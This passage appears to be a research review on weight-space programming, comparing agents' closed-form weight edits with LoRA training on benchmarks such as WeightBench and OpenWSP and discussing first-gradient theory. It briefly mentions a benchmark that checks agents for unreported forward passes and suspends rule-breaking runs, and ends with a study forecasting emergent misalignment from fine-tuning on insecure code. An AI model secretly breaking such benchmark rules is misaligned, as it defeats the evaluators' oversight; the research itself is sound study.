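Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, test weight-space programming on 42 tasks under strict limits. Agents receive the weights, a task description and a metered number of model runs. The test environment blocks gradient descent and checks for unreported forward passes. A run that breaks the rules scores zero until a person reviews it. Each task's score is

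```
gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × compute)
```

where every quantity lies between 0 and 1. An edit that closes 60% of the possible gap, costs five points on other benchmarks and uses half of both budgets would score 0.48. Damage matters far more than economy. The table gives average scores for three of the five models tested.

| Type of task | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
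|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing a fault | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognizing impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing a network from scratch | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compressing without data | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score covers only nine of the 13 tasks. Opus averaged about 0.46 on the same nine. The other four tasks involve repairing Qwen's reasoning loops, and only Opus (on three tasks) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (on one) scored above zero on them. Marasini and colleagues did not report a score for Astra, so these results don't contradict the original experiment, but they show that other strong models can't reliably repeat it under these rules.

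The low scores are harder to interpret because, for half the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution uses information or methods that agents can't use, such as gradient fitting on sample prompts. Such a solution shows that suitable weights exist, but not that anyone could find them by analysis. All scores are also lower bounds, since nobody had yet reviewed the suspended runs, including 11 of Opus's 77.

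The models did no better than chance at distinguishing impossible edits from difficult ones. An edit counted as impossible if it needed knowledge the target model had never learned. A difficult but possible edit might remove a fault that blocks a skill the target model already has. An agent that can't tell the two apart from the weights has to attempt the edit to find out whether it is possible.

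### Separating the agent's choices from the formula

*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) added several controls missing from the original experiment. Its agent, powered by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, edited Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The agent could change up to 131,072 weights and test edits on a development set up to 50 times. It could also freely use a separate pool of examples, even for gradient descent. The researchers ran each task three times and evaluated the final edits on two hidden sets.

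In the first task, the agent had to raise the model's BLEU score on solutions to differential equations. BLEU here measures how closely the written formula matches a reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. In all three runs, the agent noticed that notation affected the score. For example, the references contained `C_{1}`, but the model left out the braces.

The runs produced three edits. One changed 64 columns in layers 15 and 19, selected by the size of their gradients, with the changes fitted by gradient descent. Another changed two rows of the embedding matrix, which this model also uses as its unembedding. In the third, a trained detector for places where a brace might come next triggered a direction that was built from unembedding rows and raised the scores of tokens with braces.

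On the first hidden set, these edits raised BLEU on second-order equations by 0.11 to 0.15, from a baseline of 0.456. On the development set, random edits of the same size in the same places changed it by less than 0.01, so the gain depended on the edits' directions. Asking for the reference notation in the prompt did not help either. But the model was no better at solving the equations: substituting its answers back in showed that it solved 81% correctly before the edit and 76–83% afterward. At 1.5 times the strength of the first edit, BLEU on the development set was still above its original value, but the share of equations solved correctly had fallen from 88% to 40%.

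The edits produced a real gain on the second task, which was to label online comments with one of six emotions or "neutral." The unedited math model named an allowed label only 39% of the time, and prompts with definitions or examples barely helped or made things worse. The edits raised accuracy on the first hidden set from 8.4%, which is below the 14% expected from guessing, to 39–45%.

The simplest successful edit changed seven rows of the unembedding, one per label. The agent recorded the final stream vector h for 2,100 labeled comments and fit a linear emotion classifier using ridge regression, which has a closed-form solution. It then wrote the classifier's coefficients into the rows, with an offset so that the labels would score higher than other words. The model's state already contained information about the emotion, and the new rows let this information determine the answer.

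Koltcov and colleagues then repeated this step without an agent, using the rows the agent had chosen. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the scores for the seven labels. A label's score is high only if it is applied to most of the examples it fits and to few others.

| Edit | First hidden set | Second hidden set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| Force the model to name some label | 0.101 | not tested |
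| Random directions in the same rows | 0.103 | not tested |
| Agent's edits, three runs | 0.396–0.451 | 0.455–0.476 |
| Ridge regression without an agent | 0.424 | 0.464 |
| Logistic regression without an agent | 0.363 | 0.380 |

Ridge regression did about as well as the agent once it had the location and form of the edit. Logistic regression scored lower, so the choice of formula also matters. Logistic regression's coefficients were roughly ten times larger, so small numerical differences in h changed the answers more.

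The agent used only two to five of its 50 development tests on these tasks, but it did much of its searching on the pool, where nobody counted attempts. Koltcov and colleagues compared the agent's search with an automatic one only for pruning, which removes neurons with little loss of performance. On the emotion task, the automatic search removed 15.9% of the MLP neurons, while the two agent runs that met the performance requirement on both hidden sets removed 14% and 21.4%. They did not run an equivalent automatic search for the locations and forms of the edits.

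### Replacing the agent with four formulas

*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) presents a fixed procedure that can run without an agent. The procedure records activations in forward passes, selects the layers to edit, and applies one of four closed-form operators. It can also test the result on held-out examples and cancel the edit if it fails.

| Operator | New weights | Typical use |
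|---|---|---|
| Clip | Limit each entry to a multiple of the matrix's median size | Repair corrupted weights |
| Project or add | (I − αUUᵀ)W, or W + γedᵀ | Remove a behavior, or raise one output |
| Rescale | WG, where G adjusts the spread of each input channel | Correct for inputs that have shifted |
| Ridge | W + RXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ | Write chosen outputs for chosen inputs |

In the second row, e selects the output to raise and d is the input direction that triggers it. In the last row, the columns of X are inputs and those of R are the missing outputs, so this operator is closely related to MEMIT's formula. Yao finds a direction from two sets of examples by taking the inverse covariance times the difference of means, as in a linear classifier, then removing the parts that would respond to activations from text the edit should not affect.

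On WeightBench's four loop-repair tasks, the procedure averaged 0.373, compared with 0.284 for Opus. It beat Opus on three of the four but scored only 0.03 on the hardest. It used eight or nine of the 70 model runs allowed per task. It edited layers 22 and 23, whereas Astra had edited layers 15 and 19 and Syed's training had concentrated on the first three. Edits at several locations can therefore repair this fault, which makes it easier to find one that works.

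Yao also tested 14 association-editing tasks from OpenWSP, another November 2026 benchmark. The fixed procedure averaged 86.5 out of 100 and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 77.9, but the difference was well within the uncertainty. GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher on nine of the 14 tasks but had the lower average because it scored zero on two, so the formulas' main advantage was reliability. The tasks came from the benchmark's public practice set, and Yao had prepared one version of the ridge operator for the whole task family, which settled in advance some choices that an agent must make during each task.

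Giving agents the formulas as tools also improved their scores. Across the 15 OpenWSP editing tasks, Kimi-K3.1 averaged 10.3 when it wrote its own editing programs, 29.9 with ordinary ridge regression and 65.7 with Yao's version, which protects other associations and calculates the edit's strength. The formulas scored higher on their own, averaging 81.1, partly because the agents sometimes gave the tools incomplete lists of the words to edit.

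Yao proves a limit on such formulas. If everything before a layer stays fixed, an edit to that layer can only recombine the features it receives. Suppose three inputs produce a single feature with values 1, 2 and 3, and the desired outputs are 0, 1 and 0. No straight line passes through these points, and the best fit, a constant 1/3, leaves a total squared error of 2/3. Training only that layer by gradient descent can't do better. Getting past this limit requires changing earlier layers, by formula or by training. Removing directions has a different limit, since it can do more damage when normal activations vary more along those directions.

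Yao still leaves some tasks to language models, such as writing a control policy or building a circuit from a description, because a behavior that doesn't exist yet has no activations to measure. The fixed procedure also failed on the fifteenth OpenWSP task, which is to transfer a math skill from a fine-tuned model by changing fewer than 1% of the weights. The fine-tuned model already supplies the new values, so the problem is choosing which weights to change. A one-pass estimate of the weights' importance scored 5.1, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus, which could revise their choices, scored 44.9 and 42.3. The ridge classifier and Barry's linear program avoided part of this problem because an agent had already chosen the rows or layers. In these experiments, formulas calculated the values of an edit well, but much of the search went into deciding what to measure, where to write and what form the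 edit should take.

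## Can a closed-form edit install a procedure that the model lacks?

Astra's patch for Qwen's reasoning loops let the model finish its answers, which only helps if the reasoning is sound. Removing an obstacle to an existing skill is different from installing a procedure the model lacks. Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on one small model in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*. Their closed-form edits could not install the missing procedure, but a trained rank-one delta could. Other experiments from November 2026 did install procedures without training, but in those the editor already knew the algorithm and wrote it into the weights.

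### Two tasks that the model fails

Yang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that Astra had patched. Their first task has 128 questions about frames of reference. In one, an observer at (2, 87) faces west, and the model must say whether a landmark at (1, 62) is ahead, behind, left or right. The landmark is 1 unit west and 25 units south of the observer, so it lies mainly south, which is to the left of someone facing west. If north, east, south and west are numbered 0 to 3, and so are ahead, right, behind and left, the last step is to subtract the observer's direction from the landmark's, modulo 4. Here (2 − 3) mod 4 = 3, which means left.

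The second task, StepGame, has 200 questions about chains of spatial relations. For example, suppose X is to the right of T, T is north-east of W, and I is to the left of X. Where is W relative to I? Placing I at (0, 0) puts X at (1, 0), T at (0, 0) and W at (−1, −1), so W is to the lower left of I. The questions vary in wording and include irrelevant statements.

The table gives the average number of correct answers. Always choosing the most common answer would score 32 on the first task and 38 on the second.

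| Condition | Reference frame (of 128) | StepGame (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.0 | 38.3 |
| Patch with its entries shuffled | 2.0 | 39.5 |
| Patch | 28.3 | 67.3 |
| Patch plus the best further closed-form edit | 31.0 | 65.0 |
| Patch, method explained in the prompt | 26.0 | 61.0 |
| Patch, method and two worked examples in the prompt | 10.0 | 65.3 |
| LoRA, rank 16, trained on answers only | 30.3 | 24.3 |
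| LoRA, rank 16, trained on worked solutions | 127.7 | 189.0 |
| LoRA, rank 1, trained on worked solutions | 128.0 | 197.7 |

### What the patch repaired

The unedited model hit the 32,768-token limit on at least 126 of the 128 reference-frame questions, and the patched model hit it on three. Shuffling the patch's entries removed nearly all of its effect, so the effect depends on how the entries are arranged.

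On the reference-frame task, however, the patched model still scored slightly below 32, the score it would get by always giving the same answer. It finished its reasoning without solving the problem. On StepGame it did much better than always giving the same answer would, so it could already solve some of those questions.

Yang and colleagues also stopped the loops without changing any weights, by turning off the model's thinking mode and asking it to reason step by step in its visible answer. The unedited model then scored 38 on the reference frame, still close to the constant-answer level, and 51 on StepGame. On the two distance tasks they used to check for side effects, it scored 123 and 115 out of 128, up from 13 and 17 with thinking on and about the same as the patched model's 120 and 118. The unedited model could therefore already compare distances, but the loops had hidden this.

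Explaining the method in the prompt did not help the patched model. Adding worked examples lowered its reference-frame score to 10, partly because of formatting. About 100 of the 128 outputs ended without a readable answer. Character traits are different because a prompt can already produce them.

### Why the closed-form attempts had little to amplify

Yang and colleagues tried five times to improve on the patch with further closed-form edits, each changing at most 0.1% of the weights. In one, Astra strengthened a direction that separated early from late states in failed answers. This edit scored 31 and 65, while the patch scored 34 and 69 in the same sampling run and a random edit of matched size scored 26 and 67.

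Another attempt used eight MLP neurons to store which compass direction is ahead, behind, left or right for each heading. Accuracy on statements of this mapping rose from 26.7% to 65.3% for headings other than north. But the edited model answered only 10 of 32 development questions correctly, compared with 7 for the patch, and its StepGame score fell from 17 to 13 out of 40. The edit missed the preset thresholds, so it was not tested on the full benchmark. Some other attempts ended before any weights were edited.

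At the point where the patched model states its conclusion, a linear probe on the activations predicted the right answer 37.6% of the time, where guessing among four would give about 25%. Another probe predicted which of the two offsets was larger and was right 53.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A rank-one edit λukᵀ needs an input direction k along which the activations vary with the result of this comparison. If there is no such direction, no choice of u or λ will help.

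Even a model that represents both offsets clearly might have no such direction. Take the offsets (3, 1) and (−3, −1), where the first coordinate is larger in size, and (1, 3) and (−1, −3), where the second is. Both pairs average to (0, 0), so their difference of means is zero, and no linear probe can separate them. A few neurons can, by computing

```
|Δx| − |Δy|  =  ReLU(Δx) + ReLU(−Δx) − ReLU(Δy) − ReLU(−Δy)
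```

Someone who knows the procedure could therefore build the comparison from the offsets instead of looking for a finished copy to amplify. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed probe doesn't prove a computation is absent, and that other edits might work.

### What training needed

The successful adapters were trained on program-generated solutions with every step written out: the mapping for the observer's heading, the two offsets, the larger offset, and the conversion to an answer. So the programmers supplied the procedure, and gradient descent found weights that carry it out.

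Rank one was enough for the trained adapter, so low rank can't explain why the closed-form edits failed. The adapter did modify more of the model, because it added a rank-one change to matrices in all 24 layers. Its 676,416 trained numbers amount to 0.09% of the model's parameters, but that percentage isn't comparable to the limit on the closed-form edits, because the numbers, once multiplied out, can change every entry of the matrices they modify.

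Gradient training without worked solutions was not enough either. When the researchers trained only on the final answers, the adapter scored 30 and 24. With worked solutions, each step is a short prediction that can use the steps already written, and 448 examples were enough to reach 123 and 181. Training from the unpatched model also worked, with scores of 120 and 194, and none of its outputs reached the token limit.

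To check whether the adapters had improved simply by learning to give short answers, Yang and colleagues trained another adapter on the same solutions but shifted every conclusion to a fixed wrong answer. It gave the corresponding wrong answer on all 128 reference-frame questions and 197 of the 200 StepGame questions, so the content of the solutions mattered.

### How far the trained procedure reached

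Yang and colleagues trained two more adapters without some kinds of question, then tested the adapters on those kinds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Left out of training | Patch | Adapter without them | Adapter trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 of 196 StepGame sentence templates | 31 | 82 | 95 |
| StepGame difficulty levels 6–10 | 22 | 42 | 93 |
| Four combinations of heading and answer | 24 | 33 and 50 | 100 |

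The last row has two scores because both adapters trained without these combinations. In one typical error, an adapter correctly wrote that south is to the right of an observer facing east, then answered "behind", which would be correct for someone facing north. It had learned pairings of direction and answer instead of the general subtraction.

Training also hurt performance on the distance tasks. The patched model answered 94% and 92% of these questions correctly, while the adapters answered 0–2%. When asked which of two points was nearer, they replied with a direction such as "upper-right", as if the question were a StepGame problem. The rank-16 adapters did this even when the question was about the prices and weights of products. The rank-one adapter usually started the same way, then repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

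This damage may be avoidable. An adapter trained only on the reference frame also answered StepGame questions in the wrong format, scoring 12 out of 200, and adding StepGame examples to the training data fixed the problem. Adding a few distance questions might have protected that skill too, as adding unrelated facts did when Gangadhar and Stratos fine-tuned a model on new facts. Yang and colleagues did not test this, so their result shows the damage from training without examples of what to preserve.

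The comparison covers one small model, with one training run per adapter. The amounts of data and computation also differed greatly. The main adapters had 7,168 worked solutions available, while Astra had 72 development questions for its further edit.

### Selecting a skill or supplying a rule

As Barry recounts, Takehi and colleagues had already concluded that editing could remove an obstacle but not add a missing ability. Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) found much the same on images in *Edits Without Abilities*. They had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the same Qwen model in 12 runs, covering document reading, handwriting and visual math. On English documents, edits that mainly corrected the output format cut the character error rate from 0.67 to 0.36. On English handwriting, an edit made the model put a space before punctuation, as the reference transcripts do. Word errors fell by 40%, but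 character errors hardly changed.

Arabic handwriting was harder because the model could barely read it. The agent calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's top choice would raise the probability of the correct token only from 26.9% to 30%. One edit still reduced character errors by 20%, by making the model more consistently write what it could already partly read.

Some tasks fall between a hidden skill and a missing one because a model can do them only after seeing examples. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave agents 16 examples of each such task, including finding antonyms and adding 7. Qwen2.5-0.5B almost always failed these tasks without examples but averaged 89% with them. The agents' completed edits averaged 88–93% without examples in the prompt, compared with 88% for LoRA trained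 on the same examples.

A fixed formula that stored the average effect of the examples in one or two neurons did less well. It got 84–92% of antonyms and capitals right but at most about 1% of the arithmetic. One vector can set which kind of answer the model retrieves, but the result of an addition depends on the input number.

Some agents handled arithmetic by writing the rule themselves. Gemini 4 Argon built digit-by-digit circuits that were correct on every unseen number, but they raised perplexity from 17 to 34 in one case and above 750,000 in another. In a larger Qwen model, Gemini computed the length of every vocabulary token from its spelling, stored the lengths in the embeddings and used an attention head to sum them. The edited model then counted letters perfectly, while LoRA trained on the 16 examples scored 53%.

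### Writing a known algorithm

If a network already has most of a procedure, the missing part can be very small. *WeightCode* (Li, Cui et al., 2026) used a small transformer that could follow commands such as "walk twice" but had been trained on "jump" only on its own, and it got none of the longer "jump" commands right. A program written by Claude Opus 5.5 moved the embedding of "jump" to the average of "walk", "look" and "run", and added an output for the new action. This changed 257 weights and raised accuracy to 99.8%. The network could already combine commands, so the edit only had to make the new word fit that pattern.

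In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 add whole algorithms to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma 3 1B. Claude wrote new attention heads and MLP neurons inside the existing layers, with gates that keep them inactive outside the intended task. On one task, tracking objects as people swap them, Qwen stayed within five points of chance even with the algorithm in its prompt, but averaged about 99% with the new components.

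Addition modules, for example, use attention heads to find the two digits in the current column, a and b, and neurons to calculate (a + b + c) mod 10, where c is the carry. Because the model writes the leftmost digit first, the modules have to look ahead to determine whether a carry will arrive. They check only a limited number of columns, so a run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9 can make them fail. Such runs are rare, and the modules solved every test problem with numbers of up to 30 digits.

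The agent also wrote modules for multiplication. It could run the model only on numbers of up to six digits, but the modules scored 100% on sealed tests at lengths the original Qwen model could not handle, up to 20 digits. LoRA with the same practice budget scored 1–2%. The combined modules for the other tasks did not change the model's predictions on about a million tokens of ordinary text.

These modules are much larger than a rank-one delta, and one for multiplication had 100 attention heads and 6,252 neurons. For multiplication and object tracking, the agent also had a manual describing designs that had worked before. It designed the circuits for two other tasks, following directions and evaluating logical expressions, without a manual. Those modules were exact whenever the agent finished them, though 5 of the 50 sessions in this part of the study ran out of time. In 21 of 55 sessions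 across the study, the agent set some constants by a small numerical search, but it never fitted weights to the answers of task examples.

Marasini and colleagues assume that small edits can't add missing knowledge. The new modules show that this assumption fails when there is room for new components and the editor knows the algorithm, but they don't refute it in other cases.

The procedures in these modules all have short, exact algorithms, unlike reading Arabic handwriting or answering science questions. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, agents tried to write science knowledge into new networks and ended up compiling tables of facts. The best table scored 54.4% on multiple-choice questions, higher than small networks trained from scratch but lower than a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, which scored 82.1%.

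### Compiling the rules of a game

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) tested written weights on 20 unpublished families of grid games. A language model read each game's source code and wrote either a network or a Python program to play it. Lehmann then tested the result on levels the model had not seen. The ranges cover the four strongest models, which could revise their work after feedback.

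| Method | Unseen levels solved |
|---|---|
| Fixed network, weights learned from the shown levels | at most 11% |
| Fixed network, written weights | 33–56% |
| Network designed and written by the language model | 68–90% |
| Python program | 97–100% |

The written weights generalized better than the learned ones, but the writers could read the rules, while training used only the levels. When Lehmann also trained the fixed network on the test levels, it solved 90% of them, so weights that could solve most of those levels existed.

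The networks that the language models designed were essentially programs, with 93% of their weights exactly zero and 90% of the rest small integers or powers of two. For example, they expressed "not x" as 1 − min(ReLU(x), 1) and "and" as a product. Ordinary numerical programs with the same limits on loops and computation solved 91% of the levels, while the networks solved 79%, so writing the solution as weights probably made the task harder.

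Written weights in the fixed network were also fragile. In a sample of 18, random noise of one ten-millionth of the typical weight size cut success from 51% to 31%, largely because it disturbed the exact zeros. Noise of one ten-thousandth cut success to 5%. Further training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reduced it to 4% by the first checkpoint, and a random change of the same size did about as much damage. Three writers were asked for sturdier weights, and two of them produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise, but PPO still destroyed most of those networks' ability.

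A small edit to a trained model does not necessarily have this problem. Yang and colleagues trained the same rank-16 adapter from the patched and unpatched Qwen models. After training, the patched model scored higher on the reference frame (128 against 120) and slightly lower on StepGame (189 against 194).

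## How much of a trained update is already in the first gradient?

The adapters that let Qwen answer spatial questions were trained over many gradient steps. The first step falls between analytic construction and training because it uses the error at every token, as training does, but requires only measurements of the unchanged model.

### The gradient as a low-rank edit

A gradient step with learning rate η adds −ηG to a weight matrix. The gradient G is the sum of δₜaₜᵀ over all tokens, and over a large batch it can have full rank. Keeping only the r largest terms of its singular value decomposition gives the rank-r matrix closest to G, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

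Suppose two tokens have error signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) and activations (2, 1) and (1, 2):

```
     [ 1 ]            [ 0 ]             [ 2  1 ]
G =  [ 0 ] [ 2  1 ] + [ 1 ] [ 1  2 ] =  [ 1  2 ]
```

The singular values are 3 and 1. The larger piece has 1.5 in every entry and accounts for 9 of the 10 units of squared size. Its output direction is (1, 1), which lies between the two error signals.

An ordinary LoRA adapter BA starts with much less of the gradient than this. *ReGRA* (2026) derives its first step. The gradient for A is BᵀG, which is zero because B starts at zero, so only B changes. Leaving out LoRA's scaling factor, the adapter becomes

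```
BA = −ηGAᵀA
```

If the rows of A are orthonormal, AᵀA projects the gradient onto the input directions those rows span. LoRA initializes A randomly, so with rank 8 and 4,096 input features, the first step keeps on average 8/4,096, or about 0.2%, of the gradient's squared norm.

### When one step is enough

Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *LoRA-One*, proved that under certain assumptions, training turns a random adapter toward the first full gradient. They consider one linear layer whose correct outputs are (W + Δ)a, where Δ is an unknown low-rank change. The loss is the squared error. Before training, the layer's output is off by Δa, so the average negative gradient is

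```
−G = average of Δaaᵀ = ΔC
```

where C is the covariance of the inputs. Zhang, Liu and Chen assume that the inputs have zero mean and vary equally in every direction, so C is the identity up to sampling error. They also assume noiseless labels and more examples than input features. Under these assumptions −G is almost exactly Δ, and a single step with a learning rate of 1 nearly completes the training.

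Their first theorem is that B always stays within the output directions of the first full gradient. The second is that A turns toward the gradient's main input directions if its random starting values are small enough. A third is that an adapter built from the gradient's largest singular components is already close to Δ. They extend this result to a layer followed by a ReLU, if Δ is small compared with W. With the ReLU, the gradient is only about half of Δ because each neuron is off for about half the inputs, so the step has to be twice as large.

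The test of single steps on a real network used T5 base, an older Google language model, with the learning rate tuned for each step. The table gives percent accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive or negative, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a passage answers a question, and whether two sentences are paraphrases.

| Method | Sentiment | Grammar | Answer in passage | Paraphrase |
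|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.8 | 59.0 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| One full-gradient step, 2,048 examples | 90.9 | 69.1 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| Its rank-8 version, 8 examples | 89.9 | 69.2 | 76.3 | 68.4 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 94.0 | 72.8 | 93.0 | 68.4 |
| LoRA-One: LoRA started from the gradient | 94.5 | 82.0 | 93.4 | 87.8 |

Zhang, Liu and Chen conclude that one step can be enough on small datasets such as the grammar and paraphrase tasks, where it took less than a second. However, a model could get almost exactly the same scores as the one-step method by always giving the more common answer. In the public validation sets, 721 of 1,043 sentences are grammatical (69.1%) and 279 of 408 pairs are paraphrases (68.4%). Ordinary LoRA does no better than this on the paraphrase task, so matching its score there is little evidence that one step is enough.

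The passage task is better evidence, because its two answers are about equally common. The rank-8 step achieved 62% of LoRA's improvement on it. On a fifth task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA reached 85.3% accuracy, but accuracy was still zero after one step, probably because the model hadn't learned to write its answer in the expected form.

### Directions and coefficients

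*LoRA-DA* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) objects that single gradient steps did much worse than ordinary LoRA in the experiments that introduced these methods. This result is consistent with the theorems about LoRA training, which concern the directions an adapter uses. An adapter also needs coefficients, which determine how far the weights move along each combination of input and output directions.

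In the formula −G = ΔC, multiplying by C doesn't change the set of output directions, so for one linear layer the first gradient identifies that set exactly. But unless C is the identity, the multiplication changes the input directions and the coefficients. LoRA-One divides the gradient's singular values by the largest one and sets the overall scale with a tuned parameter instead of taking it from the gradient. It then trains as usual.

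Even the directions from the first gradient need some adjustment. An earlier method, LoRA-SB, fixes these input and output directions and trains only the coefficients between them. In Zhang, Liu and Chen's small linear simulations, LoRA-SB did not reach the best solution, while LoRA-One, which can also change the directions, did much better.

Zhang, Chu and colleagues froze the input directions, A, in Llama 2 7B and trained only B. Accuracy on GSM8K was 41.5% with a random A and 49.4% with an A calculated from a small sample of the training data. Training both matrices from the usual random start gave 53.1%. Calculating A closed about two thirds of the gap between freezing a random A and training both matrices, but B still had to be trained by gradient descent.

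### A loss with unequal curvature

A loss with two weights shows how a gradient can have the right signs and the wrong direction:

```
L = ½ [ 4(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 4)² ]
```

This is the squared-error loss for a layer with one output, C = diag(4, 1) and Δ = (1, 4). Starting from (0, 0), the negative gradient is (4, 4). Both weights should increase, but w₂ has four times as far to go as w₁. The gradient's two components are equal because the loss is four times as curved along w₁. Changing the learning rate can't correct this, since it scales both changes by the same factor. The best single step, with η = 0.4, overshoots the target for w₁ and moves w₂ less than halfway to its target.

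| Update | Weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 10 |
| One gradient step | (1.6, 1.6) | 3.6 |
| Two gradient steps | (0.64, 2.56) | 1.3 |
| Five gradient steps | (1.08, 3.69) | 0.06 |
| One step corrected for curvature | (1, 4) | 0 |

The last row uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which is diag(4, 1). Multiplying the negative gradient by H⁻¹ gives (1, 4), which is exactly the required change. For this loss H equals C, so the correction uses the inverse covariance, as ROME's formula does. ROME's covariance, however, comes from text that the edit should leave alone.

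Language models are too large for this calculation to be done exactly. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 17 million weights, so its Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. Zhang, Chu and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's probabilities are to each weight. They approximate the Fisher information with two much smaller matrices, built from the layer's inputs and its backpropagated errors. They then estimate the corrected change from 256 examples and use it to choose the adapter's starting point, favoring directions that the examples determine reliably.

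LoRA-DA's starting point gave a modest advantage after full training. In Llama 2 7B, its average score on two math benchmarks was 32.1%, compared with 31.1% for LoRA-One and 30.7% for ordinary LoRA. In the 13B model, the scores were 39.6%, 38.4% and 37.7%, respectively. LoRA-One was ahead early in training and LoRA-DA later, as one would expect if the plain gradient favors the steepest directions. But these scores come from fully trained adapters, so they don't show how much training a single corrected step could replace.

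### Task vectors as accumulated gradients

Expanding the two-step update in the example separates the first gradient from the correction that the second step makes:

```
2η(4, 4) − η²(16, 4) = (3.2, 3.2) − (2.56, 0.64) = (0.64, 2.56)
```

The first term is two steps along the original gradient. The second is the Hessian times that gradient, and it corrects for how the first step changed the gradient, which training does without computing a Hessian.

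*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino et al., 2025) proves a general version for task vectors. One epoch, or pass through the data, of full-batch gradient descent is a single step, so by definition the resulting task vector equals −η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate. With more epochs, adding task vectors differs from training on all the tasks together by a curvature term of order η². The paper bounds this term for simple feed-forward networks, and the bound grows roughly with the square of the number of epochs.

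They also measured real training on seven image-classification datasets. Gradients from the first five epochs had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient, and merging models trained for one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. These results show that early training largely sets the direction of the update, but they don't show that the first gradient does, because an epoch of ordinary training contains many small-batch steps. Merging is also a lenient test, because it can lose the extra accuracy that longer training gives each model on its own task.

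The curvature term also explains why scaling a finished task vector differs from training with a lower learning rate, as *Task Vector Descent* (2026) shows. Half of the two-step update above is (0.32, 1.28), which still points at the minimum. Two steps at half the learning rate end at (0.96, 1.44), which is not in that direction. Halving the learning rate halves the gradient term but quarters the curvature term, so the correction is smaller relative to the gradient term.

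If a model's outputs changed linearly with its weights, a formula could replace the series of training steps. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) gives this formula as a ridge regression whose features are the gradients of the model's output at its original weights. Computing it requires a gradient for each example but no repeated steps.

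They compared real LoRA runs with this linear version on RoBERTa base, a 125-million-parameter model. On sentiment classification, the two sets of predictions differed by 0.54 nats, about the gap between near certainty and 58% confidence in the same answer. Penalizing movement away from the original weights reduced the gap to 0.43 nats and barely changed the fine-tuned model's accuracy (91.2% against 91.6%), so the linear formula was still a rough guide to the fine-tuned model's predictions.

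Observing more of a training run makes its final weights easier to predict. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded how the weights changed over the first 15–20% of a 500-step reinforcement learning run on math problems. For each weight matrix, they found the single direction that best described these changes, then continued along it in a straight line. This "rank-one" trajectory is different from a rank-one edit, because the direction is a matrix that can have any rank.

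The extrapolated models scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4% on math, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% after full training. In the smallest model, though, most of the gain came early. Extrapolating only to step 100 raised its score to 67.8%, from 48.2% before training. Extrapolating too far could also make a model much worse. Extending the first 50 steps of the largest model's run to step 1,000 gave an accuracy of 22.7%, compared with 73.9% before training.

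*Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that straight lines fitted to early checkpoints predicted more than half of the parameter updates poorly. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), moderate extrapolation helped, but longer extrapolation amplified errors. Early training can provide a useful direction, but finding how far to follow it still requires testing.

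### Forecasting misalignment from the first step

Nadaf tested whether the first training step can forecast a change in behavior. The training data was code with security flaws, presented either as ordinary code or as material for a security course. The optimizer was Adam, whose first step uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. Nadaf took the inner product of this step and the gradient of the misalignment margin, the score also used to measure the effect of the failed weight edits. This inner product predicts how fast the margin will rise on each prompt.

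Across 75 groups of prompts, these predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes at six checkpoints from step 20 to step 375. The later checkpoints add little information because the margin had nearly stopped changing by step 20. On the insecure code, it had risen by an average of 37.4 nats after 20 steps and 39.5 after 375.

The forecast mostly reflects how easily each prompt's margin moves, regardless of the training data. The first-step predictions from one version of the code forecast the results of training on the other version nearly as well as on its own. The table gives the cosine between several weight changes and the margin's gradient.

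| Weight change | Cosine |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on the same code, presented as educational | 0.0179 |
| First step on harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code with the answers shuffled | 0.0317 |
| Finished deltas of three misaligned models | 0.0028–0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Such cosines are normally tiny because the weight space has about ten billion dimensions. The insecure and educational versions of the code differ consistently, but the difference is only about 7% as large as what they have in common. Harmless chat is more aligned with the misalignment margin than insecure code is. The small difference between the two versions didn't carry over to behavior. Of the answers the fine-tuned models wrote, 1.8–5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational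 version.

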